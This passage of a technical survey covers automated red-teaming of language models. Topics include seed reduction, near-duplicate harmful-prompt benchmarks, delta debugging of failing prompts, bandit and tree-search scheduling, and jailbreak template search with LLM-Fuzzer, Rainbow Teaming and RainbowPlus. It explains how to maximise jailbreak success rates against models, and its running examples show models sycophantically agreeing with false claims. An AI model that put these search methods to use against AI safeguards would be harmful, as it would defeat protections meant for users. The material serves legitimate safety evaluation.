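4. Add any result that reaches something new to the seed set, and return to step 1.

A single pass is much faster than the greedy algorithm, which searches the whole set again for each seed it picks. But a single pass has no comparable guarantee on the size of the subset. In the example with T, B and G, it keeps only T and B in the two of six possible orders where those come first, and keeps all three seeds in the other four.

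RandSet also uses fewer coverage units. It counts only *frontier nodes*, which are blocks of code the fuzzer has reached that lead directly to at least one block it hasn't. The office agent has a close equivalent. After the three requests, the tester has seen *look up* followed by every tool, but not *ask* followed by *look up*, or *send* followed by anything, so only *ask* and *send* are on the frontier. A single request reaches both, whereas covering all four observed pairs takes two.

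Xie and colleagues compared RandSet with AFL++ and with a version of AFL++ that repeatedly applied the greedy algorithm. They ran each fuzzer five times for 24 hours on 17 programs from Magma, a benchmark of known bugs. RandSet triggered 48 bugs, plain AFL++ 41, and the greedy version 38, so reducing the seed set the same way each time was slightly worse than not reducing it. On an XML library from another benchmark, the greedy version changed 1,436 different seeds in a day, while RandSet changed 10,325.

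The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shuffling, because RandSet also changed the coverage units. Its subsets averaged 6 percent of the seed set on one benchmark and 4 percent on a group of larger programs, compared with 15 and 12 percent for the greedy version. Xie and colleagues mainly credit the frontier nodes for the smaller subsets. Shuffling is still quick enough to try with prompts, where even the slowest set-cover algorithm usually takes less time than generating a few model answers.

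### Near-duplicate prompts

Public sets of test prompts can be very repetitive. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, examined AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. They called a prompt unique if its similarity to every other prompt was below a chosen threshold. At 0.85, only about 11 percent of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94 percent of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At 0.95, more than 45 percent of AdvBench prompts still had a near-copy. HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, was much less repetitive, with 16 percent duplicates at 0.85, compared with 3.5 percent in its mathematics sample.

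About 57 AdvBench prompts, or 11 percent of the set, are unique at a threshold of 0.85. Removing duplicates could leave a larger share, because one prompt from each group of duplicates would also remain. The other 463 prompts could form anywhere from one group to 231, so between 11 and 55 percent of the set would be left.

Two requests can also get a high similarity score because they share a phrase such as "write a tutorial", even if they concern different harms. Golchin and Wetter give examples of duplicates that repeat the same request, but the similarity score alone isn't enough to show that every pair does.

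The usual way to remove near-duplicates is to go through the prompts in order and keep each one whose similarity to every prompt already kept is below a threshold. The result depends on the order. Suppose the threshold is 0.85, Q has a similarity of 0.88 to both P and R, and P and R have a similarity of 0.75 to each other. Starting with P keeps P and R, while starting with Q keeps only Q.

The result also depends heavily on the similarity threshold, as Zhu and colleagues found. One way to choose it is to sample pairs of prompts at each level of similarity, run each prompt several times, and find the level above which the target model nearly always behaves the same way on both prompts in a pair. This requires some test runs, but it bases the threshold on the model's behaviour rather than on how similar the texts look.

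#### The effective number of prompts

A tester may prefer to keep the near-copies and discount them when reporting the size of the set. With *sᵢⱼ* as the similarity of prompts *i* and *j*, from 0 to 1, and *sᵢᵢ* = 1,

effective number = Σᵢ (1 / Σⱼ *sᵢⱼ*).

Each prompt's weight is 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to all prompts in the set, including itself. Ten exact copies have a weight of 1/10 each, so together they count as one prompt. If similarities above the threshold count as 1 and the rest as 0, the total for P, Q and R is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/2 = 1.33, whatever their order.

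Setting low similarities to zero matters because embedding models often give unrelated texts a similarity slightly above zero. If 100 unrelated prompts all had a similarity of 0.1 to one another, the formula would give a count of 9.2 instead of 100.

Unlike the Vendi score, this number doesn't fall when one group becomes much larger than the others. Neither can be used to work out how precisely the set estimates a failure rate, because that depends on how strongly the results are correlated. If every pair of *n* results has correlation *r*, their average is only as precise as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent results. With 50 prompts and a correlation of 0.2, that is fewer than five.

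### Coverage, scores and failures need different subsets

When testers shorten a prompt set, they may want to preserve its coverage, the scores or rankings it produces for models, or the prompts that cause the most failures.

| Prompt | Behaviours it tests | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sycophancy, invented sources | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | Privacy, false claims of completed actions | Pass | Pass | Pass |
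| 3 | Sycophancy | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 4 | Sycophancy | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 5 | Invented sources | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 6 | Invented sources | Pass | Pass | Fail |

If the set has room for only two prompts, prompts 1 and 2 cover all four behaviours, but every model passes them. Prompts 3 and 4 cause the most failures, but they cover only one behaviour and make the models look equally bad. Prompts 5 and 6 rank the models correctly, but they also cover only one behaviour.

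#### Preserving scores

Prompts 5 and 6 preserve the models' ranking but not their scores. The three models fail 33, 50 and 67 percent of all six prompts, but 0, 50 and 100 percent of these two. Preserving the scores requires one prompt from each group of prompts that produce the same pattern of results. Prompts 1, 3, 5 and 6, with weights of 2, 2, 1 and 1, reproduce all three failure rates exactly.

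*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) uses a statistical version of this idea for tests of knowledge and skill. It groups questions by how earlier models answered them, keeps one representative question from each group and weights it by the group's size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions, 100 selected questions were enough to estimate a model's score to within about two percentage points on average.

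Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) later found, in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, that a random sample combined with a simple regression did better than most of the specialised methods. All the methods were much less accurate for new models stronger than the ones used to select the questions.

Safety tests pose a further problem because all the prompts that every earlier model passed have the same pattern of results. Prompts 1 and 2 in the table are interchangeable for scoring, so the tester could drop prompt 2, which is the only test of privacy. If the next model discloses private data, the shortened set will miss it.

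#### Keeping the prompts that cause failures

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, set out to build a compact benchmark that many models would fail. They started with 200 harmful requests, or *goals*, from HarmBench and had existing attack programs rewrite them in many ways. They ran the resulting pool on four small open models, the development models, and used the results to select 500 prompts. Ten other models then took the test. The team compared four selection rules:

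- *RandomSelection* picks prompts from the pool at random.
- *RankBySuccess* picks the prompts on which the most development models failed.
- *BestPerGoal* goes through the goals in turn. For each one, it adds the unused prompt that makes the most development models fail on that goal, and it repeats the cycle until the set is full.
- *CombinedSelection* picks the best prompt for each goal, then fills the remaining places by RankBySuccess.

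The table gives the results for single-turn prompts. "Goals included" is a form of input coverage, and "goals failed" is a form of failure coverage, averaged over the ten models. "Pairs separated" is the share of the 45 model pairs whose failure rates had non-overlapping 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Selection rule | Failure rate | Goals included | Goals failed | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
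| RandomSelection | 53.1% | 95% | 66.7% | 86.7% |
| RankBySuccess | 81.8% | 77.5% | 66.9% | 71.1% |
| BestPerGoal | 73.3% | 100% | 85.4% | 84.4% |
| CombinedSelection | 80.3% | 100% | 81.0% | 75.6% |

RankBySuccess raised the failure rate by 29 percentage points over random selection but exposed failures on practically the same share of goals. The additional failures were mostly repeats, and 45 of the 200 goals were left untested. CombinedSelection had a failure rate only 1.5 points lower than RankBySuccess and exposed failures on 14 percentage points more of the goals. In the multi-turn experiment, it had the highest failure rate, at 78.1 percent. For most testers, reserving one place per goal therefore seems well worth a slightly lower failure rate.

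Zhang and colleagues recommend BestPerGoal for telling models apart, but the evidence is weak. Random selection separated one more pair of models than BestPerGoal in the single-turn version, and BestPerGoal separated the fewest pairs of all four rules in the multi-turn version. Rankings were fairly stable when the team changed how it built the benchmark. A second RankBySuccess set, which shared no prompts with the first, gave a ranking that had a correlation of 0.82 with the original ranking.

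These results also show that removing near-duplicates by meaning is risky. The original HarmBench requests produced a failure rate of 18.4 percent, while randomly chosen rewrites of them produced 53.1 percent. A filter that treated each rewrite as a copy of its original could keep the version models refuse and discard the one they answer. Selecting for failures biases any failure rate calculated from the set, so these percentages don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use.

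### Failures that minimisation discards

Each kind of subset keeps what the tester measured and may lose everything else. The most serious loss is a rare failure that the coverage units don't record. Suppose 1,000 prompts are divided evenly among 100 categories. In one category, a single prompt reveals that the model invents a source when the user mentions a deadline. The categories don't include deadlines, so all ten prompts in that category look equivalent, and a random choice of one prompt per category has a 10 percent chance of keeping the one that reveals the failure. If there are five such failures, each in a different category, the chance of losing all of them is 59 percent (0.9⁵).

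Coverage will be 100 percent before and after the reduction, so measuring it won't detect behaviours lost with the discarded prompts. A fuzzer can sometimes rediscover those behaviours through mutation, but a fixed benchmark can't recover them because nobody runs the discarded prompts again.

Testers have several inexpensive ways to reduce the loss:

- *Keep confirmed failures.* If a prompt has already exposed a failure, it can stay in the set regardless of its coverage, as a check that the problem doesn't return.
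- *Cover each unit more than once.* Keeping three prompts per category instead of one raises the chance of preserving the deadline prompt from 10 to 30 percent, at three times the cost.
- *Rotate the prompts.* If the tester stores all 1,000 and runs a different one from each category on every new version of the model, each test costs the same as before, and every prompt gets a turn within ten versions.

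Rotating prompts is similar to RandSet's reselection, but it makes results harder to compare between versions. Keeping a small group of prompts fixed would make comparison easier.

### Shortening one failing prompt

Prompt reduction, a separate task from choosing a subset, removes as much text as possible from a single failing prompt while the failure persists. Shorter prompts make it easier to see what caused a failure and whether two failing prompts expose the same weakness.

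The standard method for ordinary software is delta debugging, which Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) describe in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*. Applied to the sentences of a prompt, it works as follows:

1. Divide the prompt into two parts.
2. Test each part alone. If the model still fails on one, keep only that part and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, remove each part in turn and test what is left. If the model still fails, keep the shorter version, divided as before but without the removed part, and return to step 2.
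4. If neither step helps, divide the text into twice as many parts, or into single sentences if there are too few for that, and return to step 2.
5. Stop when the parts are single sentences and removing any one of them makes the failure disappear.

Suppose a user's message has eight sentences about a pub quiz. In sentence 3 the user claims to teach geography, and in sentence 6 they ask the model to confirm that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The model agrees only if both sentences are present. Neither half causes the failure alone, so the algorithm divides the message into four pairs of sentences. No pair causes it alone either, but the failure persists after the algorithm removes sentences 1 and 2, and then 7 and 8. It then tries single sentences and removes 4 and 5. The algorithm needs 16 different tests to reduce the message to the claim of expertise and the false statement.

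The final version is minimal only in the sense that removing any single sentence makes the failure disappear. A completely different, shorter prompt might cause the same failure. In the worst case, reducing a prompt of *n* sentences takes *n*² + 3*n* tests, or 1,720 for forty sentences.

#### Random answers

Delta debugging assumes that a test gives the same result every time. Suppose instead that the quiz message makes the model agree in 30 percent of runs, and that removing irrelevant sentences doesn't change this rate. In the example, the algorithm has to accept four good reductions. If it runs each version once, the probability that it accepts all four is 0.3⁴, or less than 1 percent, so it will usually reject good reductions and stop with a prompt that is too long.

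If the algorithm runs each version ten times and accepts it when the model fails at least once, a version with a 30 percent failure rate has a 97 percent chance of being accepted, but one with a 2 percent failure rate still has an 18 percent chance. Over many rounds, the algorithm can therefore shorten the prompt until it rarely triggers the failure.

A better rule is to require a minimum failure rate. If the algorithm runs each version twenty times and accepts it when the model fails at least four times, a version with a 30 percent failure rate passes 89 percent of the time, and one with a 2 percent rate passes about once in 1,700 attempts. A version with a 10 percent rate still passes 13 percent of the time, so the tester should measure the final version again with new runs. The 16 tests in the example require 320 answers, which take about 27 minutes at five seconds each. The worst case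 for a forty-sentence prompt would take two days.

Shortening a message can also change the failure. The model might still give a wrong answer about Australia because the message has become ambiguous, not because it is deferring to an expert. The judge therefore has to check for the original failure, not just any bad answer.

Whole conversations are harder to shorten than single messages. If a tester removes one of the user's messages, the model's recorded reply to it no longer makes sense. The tester can remove that reply too, but later replies may still refer to the removed messages. Letting the model write new replies avoids this inconsistency, but the conversation may then go in another direction. If the failure disappears, the tester can't tell whether the cause was the missing message or the new replies.

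## Choosing and changing prompts by the failures they cause

Even a well-reduced seed set usually contains more prompts than a tester can vary and run. *Seed scheduling* is the choice of which seed to change next and how many variants of it to try. Fuzzers mostly schedule seeds by the new behaviour their variants reach, whereas many prompt-testing tools schedule them by the failures their variants cause.

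### Schedules in software fuzzing

A seed's *energy* is the number of variants a fuzzer generates from it in one turn. AFL gives a seed roughly the same energy every time, often about 80,000 variants, which takes about a minute. Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (2016), found that most of this work is repetitive. After ten minutes on one program, 30 percent of the paths AFL had discovered had received only one input each, while 10 percent had received between 1,000 and 100,000 each. The paths that receive the most inputs often belong to code that rejects invalid files.

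Their tool, AFLFast, moves effort towards rarely used paths. In its main schedule,

energy = min(α · 2ˢ / (β · *f*), *M*),

where α is AFL's own rating of the seed, *s* is the number of turns the seed has already had, *f* is the number of inputs so far that followed the same path, β is a constant that keeps the first turns short, and *M* is an upper limit. A new seed therefore gets a brief trial, and its energy doubles with each turn unless many other inputs are already following its path.

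Böhme and colleagues illustrate the saving with a program that crashes only on the input "bad!" and checks one character at a time. A random edit has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the next character right. With a constant energy of about 65,000, the fuzzer generates about 262,000 inputs to reach the crash. With a schedule closely related to the one above, it needs about 4,000. In 24-hour runs on a set of GNU tools, AFLFast found nine previously unreported vulnerabilities, three of which AFL missed.

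Dividing by *f* can backfire, though, because once *f* is very large, a seed gets almost no energy, even if its neighbourhood still contains something new. *A Feature-Oriented Corpus for Understanding, Evaluating and Improving Fuzz Testing* (2019) describes a test program on which AFLFast found no new paths after 6,360 seconds, while AFL kept finding them until it crashed the program.

*Boosting Fuzzer Efficiency* (Böhme, Manès and Cha, 2023) describes Entropic, which gives priority to seeds whose variants behave differently from one another. It scores each seed by entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where each *p* is the share of the seed's variants that show one kind of behaviour. Suppose all twelve variants of one seed make a model correct the user plainly, while the twelve variants of another produce six plain corrections, three hedged ones and three cases of agreement. The seeds score 0 and 1.04.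 An untried seed would also score 0 and so never be chosen. Entropic therefore adds one to the count for each kind of behaviour, which changes the scores to 0.49 and 1.06 and gives the untried seed 1.10, the highest of the three.

Entropic counts only rare behaviours, because counting branches that nearly every input takes made all the seeds look alike. After six hours, it had covered more code than the previous schedule of LibFuzzer, a widely used fuzzer, on about 77 percent of 263 programs. It is now LibFuzzer's default.

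Neither schedule transfers directly to prompts. At five seconds per test, 80,000 variants of one seed would take more than four and a half days, so a tester has to choose a seed again after every variant or small batch.

### The bandit rule

This choice is a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines. A gambler has to decide between a machine that has paid out fairly often and one that hardly anybody has tried. A common solution is to give each seed an upper confidence bound, which is an optimistic estimate of its failure rate, and pick the seed with the highest:

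score = failures / tries + √(2 ln *N* / tries),

where *N* is the number of tries across all seeds. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as a seed gets more tries. With only two seeds and eleven tries so far, the scores might be:

| Record of the seed | Failure rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 failures in 10 tries | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 0 failures in 1 try | 0.00 | 2.19 | 2.19 |

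The rule picks the second seed because one pass is very little evidence about it. If its variants keep passing, the rule tries it five more times and then goes back to the first seed.

Thompson sampling makes the same trade-off randomly. For each seed, it draws a random failure rate from the range that is plausible given the results so far, then picks the seed with the highest draw. If all failure rates were equally plausible at the start, it would choose the second seed 46 percent of the time. *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* (2018) applied the method to AFL. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, use it to choose among categories of risk instead of individual seeds, so there are far fewer options to learn about.

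### Seeds that descend from other seeds

The bandit rule works best with a fixed list of options, but a fuzzer keeps adding seeds. If a seed produces three failing variants and the tester keeps them all, each starts with no record and a large bonus, even though its parent's results are some evidence of how it will perform. Tree search uses this evidence by storing each variant under the seed it came from and crediting every result to all its ancestors. The search can then choose a promising family first, and then a member of it.

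Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Fuzzer*, applied this to jailbreaks with a tool they had first released in 2023 as GPTFuzzer. Its seeds were 77 templates, reusable texts into which the program inserts a question that the model should refuse. Each template in the tree has a count of visits, a total reward and a score from the formula above, with its parent's visits as *N*. One round works as follows:

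1. Start at the top of the tree and move repeatedly to the child with the highest score. Stop at a template with no children, or earlier with a 10 percent chance at each step.
2. Have a language model change the chosen template, insert one or more questions, and send the results to the target model.
3. Set the reward to the share of answers that the judge marks as failures. If the reward is above zero, add the new template to the tree, and subtract 0.1 from the reward for every template on the path, but never let it fall below 0.2.
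4. Add one visit and the reward to every template on the path, and update the scores.

The early stop lets the search return to good templates that already have children. The deduction keeps one family of templates from growing ever deeper, but it also discards information about success rates. On a path of three templates, a new template gets a reward of 0.2 whether it succeeds on 1 percent of the questions or 50 percent.

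Yu and colleagues tested each selection rule with 50,000 queries to Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 100 questions on which none of the original templates had worked. Each new template took 100 queries, so each rule could try only 500 templates. The table gives the share of questions on which the best template, or at least one of the best five, caused a failure.

| Selection rule | Best template | Best five |
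|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.3% | 55.5% |
| Each seed in turn | 29.2% | 56.6% |
| Bandit rule | 53.8% | 81.7% |
| Standard tree search | 50.2% | 78.4% |
| Modified tree search | 57.8% | 85.0% |

Most of the improvement over random selection comes simply from using earlier results to choose templates. The plain bandit rule accounts for about 26 of the 29.5 percentage points between random selection and the full method on the five-template measure, and standard tree search does slightly worse than the bandit. The remaining 3.3 points are about the size of the full method's standard deviation over five runs (3.6), so the evidence that the tree itself helps is weak. All the percentages are also somewhat inflated, because the search picked its best templates by their results on the same 100 questions.

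### Mutation by a language model

LLM-Fuzzer's language model can rephrase a template, shorten it, extend it, combine it with another, or write a new one in a similar style. When Yu and colleagues removed these operations one at a time, the five-template result fell from 85.0 percent to between 79.2 percent (without combining) and 83.8 percent (without rephrasing). No single operation was essential, and the smaller differences could be chance.

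A rewritten prompt can read well but no longer test what the tester intended. Suppose that in the seed prompt, a user confidently says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A rewrite might shorten this to "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", which puts no pressure on the model to agree. If each rewrite preserves the intended test 95 percent of the time, only about 60 percent of prompts will still have it after ten successive rewrites.

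Language models also tend to repeat certain phrasings and scenarios, so prompts generated from very different seeds can end up sounding alike. Feedback makes this worse, because the generator produces more prompts in a style that causes a few early failures. To counter this, CART has its generator vary the subject, role, language and format of later prompts. It also records each prompt's source and how the generator changed it, so a reviewer can see where a series of prompts went wrong.

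*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) avoids repeated rewriting by mutating labels. A request to an in-car assistant might have the labels "restaurant", "Italian" and "rating 4". The search changes the first two to "bakery" and "French", and a language model then writes a new request from the labels. Fixed rules remove impossible combinations, such as a type of food for a car repair shop. Wording errors don't pass from one request to the next, but the search can vary only what the labels describe, and the language model may still ignore a label.

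The mutating model may also refuse to help, especially if the seed concerns a serious harm. A program that doesn't check for this will send the refusal to the target model as if it were a test prompt, and the judge will probably record a pass. Discarding the refusals keeps these passes out of the results, but the subjects that the mutating model refuses most often still get the fewest tests. Logging the refusals by category at least shows where tests are missing.

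### When almost every answer is a refusal

All these selection rules work only if some seeds do better than others. A well-trained model may refuse nearly everything, so that almost every seed has the same record. If one test in 1,000 causes a failure, a run of 500 tests has a 61 percent chance of finding none. LLM-Fuzzer would then add nothing to its tree, and the search would change the original templates more or less at random.

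A single failure barely changes how the bandit rule divides tries among seeds. Suppose 20 seeds have had 50 tries each, and one of them has caused one failure. Its failure rate is 0.02 higher than the others', but every seed has a bonus of about 0.53. The rule therefore gives that seed only four extra tries before returning to the others.

One solution is a graded score. In the Sydney example, a judge might give 0 for a plain correction, 0.3 for a hedged one, 0.6 for an answer that calls the matter debatable, and 1 for agreement. Two seeds that have never caused a failure can then have different average scores. LLM-Fuzzer gets a graded reward by trying each template on many questions, which takes many more queries. CART computes a risk score from the judge's ratings of a problem's severity, reach and reproducibility, and from the judge's confidence.

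Using graded scores assumes that a half-bad answer is a step towards a bad one, but a model may hedge readily and never go further. Graded scores are also harder to judge than pass or fail. When Zhang and colleagues had other models review CART's verdicts, the reviewers agreed closely on whether a test had failed but less consistently on the risk score. A search guided by small differences in the score may therefore be following noise in the judge's scoring.

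Coverage feedback doesn't depend on failures, so it can keep the search from returning to the same few seeds. However, it doesn't indicate which new topic is closer to a failure, and response coverage also stalls if the model always answers with the same refusal. Measures based on activations, such as RACC, can distinguish prompts that draw identical refusals, although the evidence that RACC favours failing prompts is weak. Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026) report in *NeuronFuzz* that a search guided by safety-related signals inside the target model found more failures than existing methods, so such signals are promising for testers with access to the weights.

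Testers can also start with past success rates from elsewhere. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) finds that these rates give a search a strong start, and that new results help correct them when the target or its defences change.

A graded score is probably the best first choice for a tester without access to the weights, if the judge gives similar scores to the same answer on repeated runs. Coverage feedback is a sensible fallback when the scores are all close to zero.

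### Feedback against fresh sampling

A tester could ignore feedback and have a language model write every prompt independently. Whether using feedback works better than this with the same number of queries depends on how unevenly the failures are spread.

Suppose that 10 of 100 seeds cause a failure in 20 percent of tries, the other 90 never do, and the budget is 500 queries. Trying each seed five times would produce about 10 failures. Trying each seed three times, then spending the remaining 200 queries on the seeds that caused a failure, would produce about 46. But if every seed had a failure rate of 2 percent, both methods would produce about 10 failures.

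The extra failures are also less varied. In the uneven case, the guided search finds 46 failures, but they come from about five of the ten productive seeds because it misses the rest in the first three tries. The even spread finds 10 failures from about seven seeds.

Sorokin and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than a million tests. They compared guided search with random and combinatorial search in 18 configurations, covering safety questions, in-car navigation and control of car functions. Guided search found substantially more failures in nearly all of them. Versions that also rewarded distance from an archive of earlier failures found fewer failures than plain guided search, but of more types. *STELLAR* (2026), which describes an earlier version of the tool, used a fixed search budget and excluded duplicates and invalid prompts, so copies of one failure couldn't inflate the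 count.

The evidence from jailbreak searches is less favourable. *Red-TTT* (2026) reports that, with equal query budgets, two methods that refined prompts step by step or by tree search did worse than independent sampling, while a method that updated the generator during the test did better. Step-by-step methods may do worse because they commit many queries to one line of attempts, so a poor start wastes more queries.

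Two recent comparisons come from outside safety testing of language models:

- *Where World Models Break* (2026) looked for errors in world models, which predict how an environment will change. With 64 queries per run, random search reached a preset error score in 10.9 percent of runs, and an upper-confidence-bound rule did so in 40.6 percent. Both chose from a fixed library of 12,016 inputs, so the rule didn't have to write anything.
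- *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) had four language models propose patterns for explaining the two games, using about the same number of tokens with and without feedback. Feedback gave better average scores than independent proposals for three of the models. For one of those three, a list of its earlier proposals without any results worked about as well, which suggests that the benefit came largely from avoiding repetition.

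Many other reported gains don't show whether feedback itself helps. CART found more failures than a replay of fixed prompts on every target that had a baseline, but it also rewrote the prompts, which a generator could have done without feedback. *JevAdvBench* (2026) found that a full search did far better than a single proposal, but it attributes the gain to the combination of a larger budget, a choice among candidates and feedback. Even LLM-Fuzzer's random baseline adds successful templates to the pool and mutates them, so it isn't fresh sampling.

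A clean test would compare three versions of the same generator: one that writes each prompt independently, one that sees its earlier prompts but not their results, and one that sees both. Each would get the same number of answers from the target model, and the tester would count both the distinct failures and the total failures each version finds. The budget should also include generator and judge calls, since a guided search may use several for every query to the target.

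## Keeping a varied archive of prompts

A search guided by failures can keep finding the same weakness. Suppose that in half the prompts in a seed set a user claims expertise, and in the other half a user merely objects to a correction. The model agrees with a false statement half the time in the first kind and a quarter of the time in the second. If every seed produces the same number of variants and the search keeps only those that cause a failure, the ratio of expertise prompts to objection prompts doubles each round. After five rounds, expertise prompts make up 97 percent of the seed set, although the model still gives way to objections as often as before.

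Training a generator to cause failures also makes its prompts less varied. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, report that a language model given a few examples writes varied test prompts that seldom cause failures, while reinforcement learning, which adjusts the generator to earn higher scores, produces successful prompts that are very alike.

An archive counters this by comparing each prompt only with others of the same kind, so an expertise prompt can never displace an objection prompt, however often it succeeds.

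### MAP-Elites

The usual algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. It is a form of *quality-diversity search*, which looks for a collection of solutions that are both good and different from one another. The tester builds a category grid from a few *descriptors*, such as the subject and the user's manner, and the archive stores the highest-scoring prompt found so far for each cell. Adapted to prompts, the algorithm runs as follows:

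1. Put one or more starting prompts in their cells.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and take its prompt as the parent.
3. Choose a target cell.
4. Have a language model change the parent to fit the target cell.
5. Send the new prompt to the target model and have the judge score the answer.
6. If the target cell is empty, or the new prompt scores higher than its occupant, store the new prompt there. Otherwise discard it.
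7. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The original algorithm has no step 3. It changes the parent at random and works out afterwards which cell the result belongs in.

Testers usually report two numbers for an archive. One is coverage, here the share of cells that contain a prompt. The other is the sum of the scores in all filled cells, often called the QD-score.

Suppose a tester wants to know when a model agrees with false statements. The grid has two subjects (geography and history) and two manners (tentative and confident). The judge uses the same graded scale as in the earlier Sydney example, from 0 for a plain correction to 1 for agreement. The archive starts with one prompt, in which a confident user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model hedges. Three updates follow:

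- *Update 1.* The search takes the Sydney prompt as the parent and confident history as the target. In the new prompt, a user insists that the First World War began in 1915 and adds that a school textbook says so. The model calls the date debatable. The cell is empty, so the search stores the prompt.
- *Update 2.* The history prompt becomes the parent, and confident geography is the target. The new user says that a school textbook names Sydney as the capital, and the model agrees. The new prompt scores 1 and replaces the original Sydney prompt, which scored 0.3.
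- *Update 3.* The new Sydney prompt is the parent, and tentative geography is the target. A user asks whether they remember their textbook correctly, and the model plainly corrects them. The search stores the prompt anyway because the cell is empty.

| | Geography, tentative | Geography, confident | History, tentative | History, confident | Coverage | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
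| Start | empty | 0.3 | empty | empty | 25% | 0.3 |
| Update 1 | empty | 0.3 | empty | 0.6 | 50% | 0.9 |
| Update 2 | empty | 1 | empty | 0.6 | 50% | 1.6 |
| Update 3 | 0 | 1 | empty | 0.6 | 75% | 1.6 |

The second update shows the advantage of taking parents from other cells. The textbook detail first appeared in a history prompt and then worked even better in geography. The third update raises coverage without finding a failure, so coverage alone can mislead. The sum of the scores can also mislead, because four hedged answers add up to 1.2, more than one outright agreement.

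### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to use quality-diversity search to find prompts that make language models fail. Its main grid combined ten risk categories with ten attack styles, such as role play and misspelling, to make 100 cells. The same model, Llama 2 70B, wrote the prompts and judged the answers.

The method adds three things to the basic algorithm:

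- *A preference for weak cells.* The search chooses target cells with low scores more often. Choosing the target beforehand also avoids the need for a classifier to sort the prompts, and it stops the generator from neglecting whole categories.
- *A similarity filter.* Before testing a new prompt, the program compares its wording with the parent's using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences. It discards the prompt if the overlap is too high, which happened to about 24 percent of them.
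- *Pairwise judging.* The judge doesn't give a score. It sees the target model's answers to the new prompt and to the current occupant and picks the more unsafe one, voting several times with the order swapped. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this partly because a prompt that has the highest possible score can never be replaced by a better one.

After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged that about 92 of the 100 prompts drew unsafe answers from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B. For Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, the figure was 98. Since each cell holds one prompt, these figures are close to failure coverage of the grid, not the success rate across all attempts.

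The search also did better than two simpler versions, one that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that changed prompts only within their own cells. In a separate experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues looked for trivia questions that the model answers wrongly. The full method filled 97 percent of the cells, compared with 90 percent for a version that wrote each question from scratch.

Removing the similarity filter raised the success rate from 92 to 99 percent but made the prompts much more alike. Their average word overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search reused effective wording in many cells. Many prompts in such an archive may expose the same weakness. For a tester who wants to know how many ways a model can fail, the extra variety from keeping the filter seems worth a success rate seven percentage points lower.

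The number of successful prompts depended heavily on which classifier judged the answers. In another experiment, the team used Rainbow Teaming to generate 1,000 prompts for 100 specific harmful behaviours from the JailbreakBench benchmark, and counted a prompt as successful if any of four answers was harmful. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, counted 66 successes covering 41 behaviours, while the benchmark's own classifier counted only 8, covering 7 behaviours. PAIR, a method that refines prompts for one behaviour at a time, produced 2,000 prompts with the same generator, of which Llama Guard counted 14 as successful and the benchmark's classifier counted 1. Rainbow Teaming did better than PAIR according to both classifiers.

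#### Training on the archive

The archive can also provide training data. Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 archives against Llama 2-chat 7B, 1,500 prompts in all, and had a larger model write safe refusals to them. They trained the 7B model on 12 of the archives and tested it on the other three. The attack success rate fell from 92 to 0.3 percent, while scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point.

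But a new search against the retrained model reached a success rate of 39 percent. That is still a large improvement on 92 percent, but far smaller than the one measured with the stored prompts. To check whether training has worked, testers should therefore repeat the search.

Samvelyan (2024) reports in his doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, that Rainbow Teaming helped to evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

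### Several prompts in one cell

When a cell holds only one prompt, each replacement deletes a prompt that might have exposed a different weakness. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets a cell hold any number of prompts. A new prompt joins its cell if the judge's probability that the answer is unsafe is above 0.6. Of the three new prompts in the two-by-two example, only the Sydney prompt that scored 1 would join.

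This rule scores each prompt on its own. Pairwise judging would become slow as the cells filled up, since judging 20 new prompts against 50 occupants takes 1,000 comparisons, while scoring the new prompts takes 20 judgements.

After 1,000 iterations against Ministral-8B, RainbowPlus had stored an average of 10,418 prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. Much of this difference comes from the design, because Rainbow Teaming can store at most 100 prompts in a grid of that size. For a fairer comparison, Dang and colleagues took only the highest-scoring prompt from each RainbowPlus cell. With starting prompts from one dataset, this set had a success rate of 95.55 percent, compared with 54.36 percent for Rainbow Teaming. The largest gap was on Gemma-2-9b, where the success rates were 89 percent for RainbowPlus and 3 percent for Rainbow Teaming.

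Rainbow Teaming did much worse here than in its original tests, where it exceeded 90 percent on every model. The target models were different, and the generator had 3 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, so the baseline may have been unusually weak. Both methods ran for the same number of iterations, but RainbowPlus generates 20 candidates per iteration, so the number of tests may have differed.

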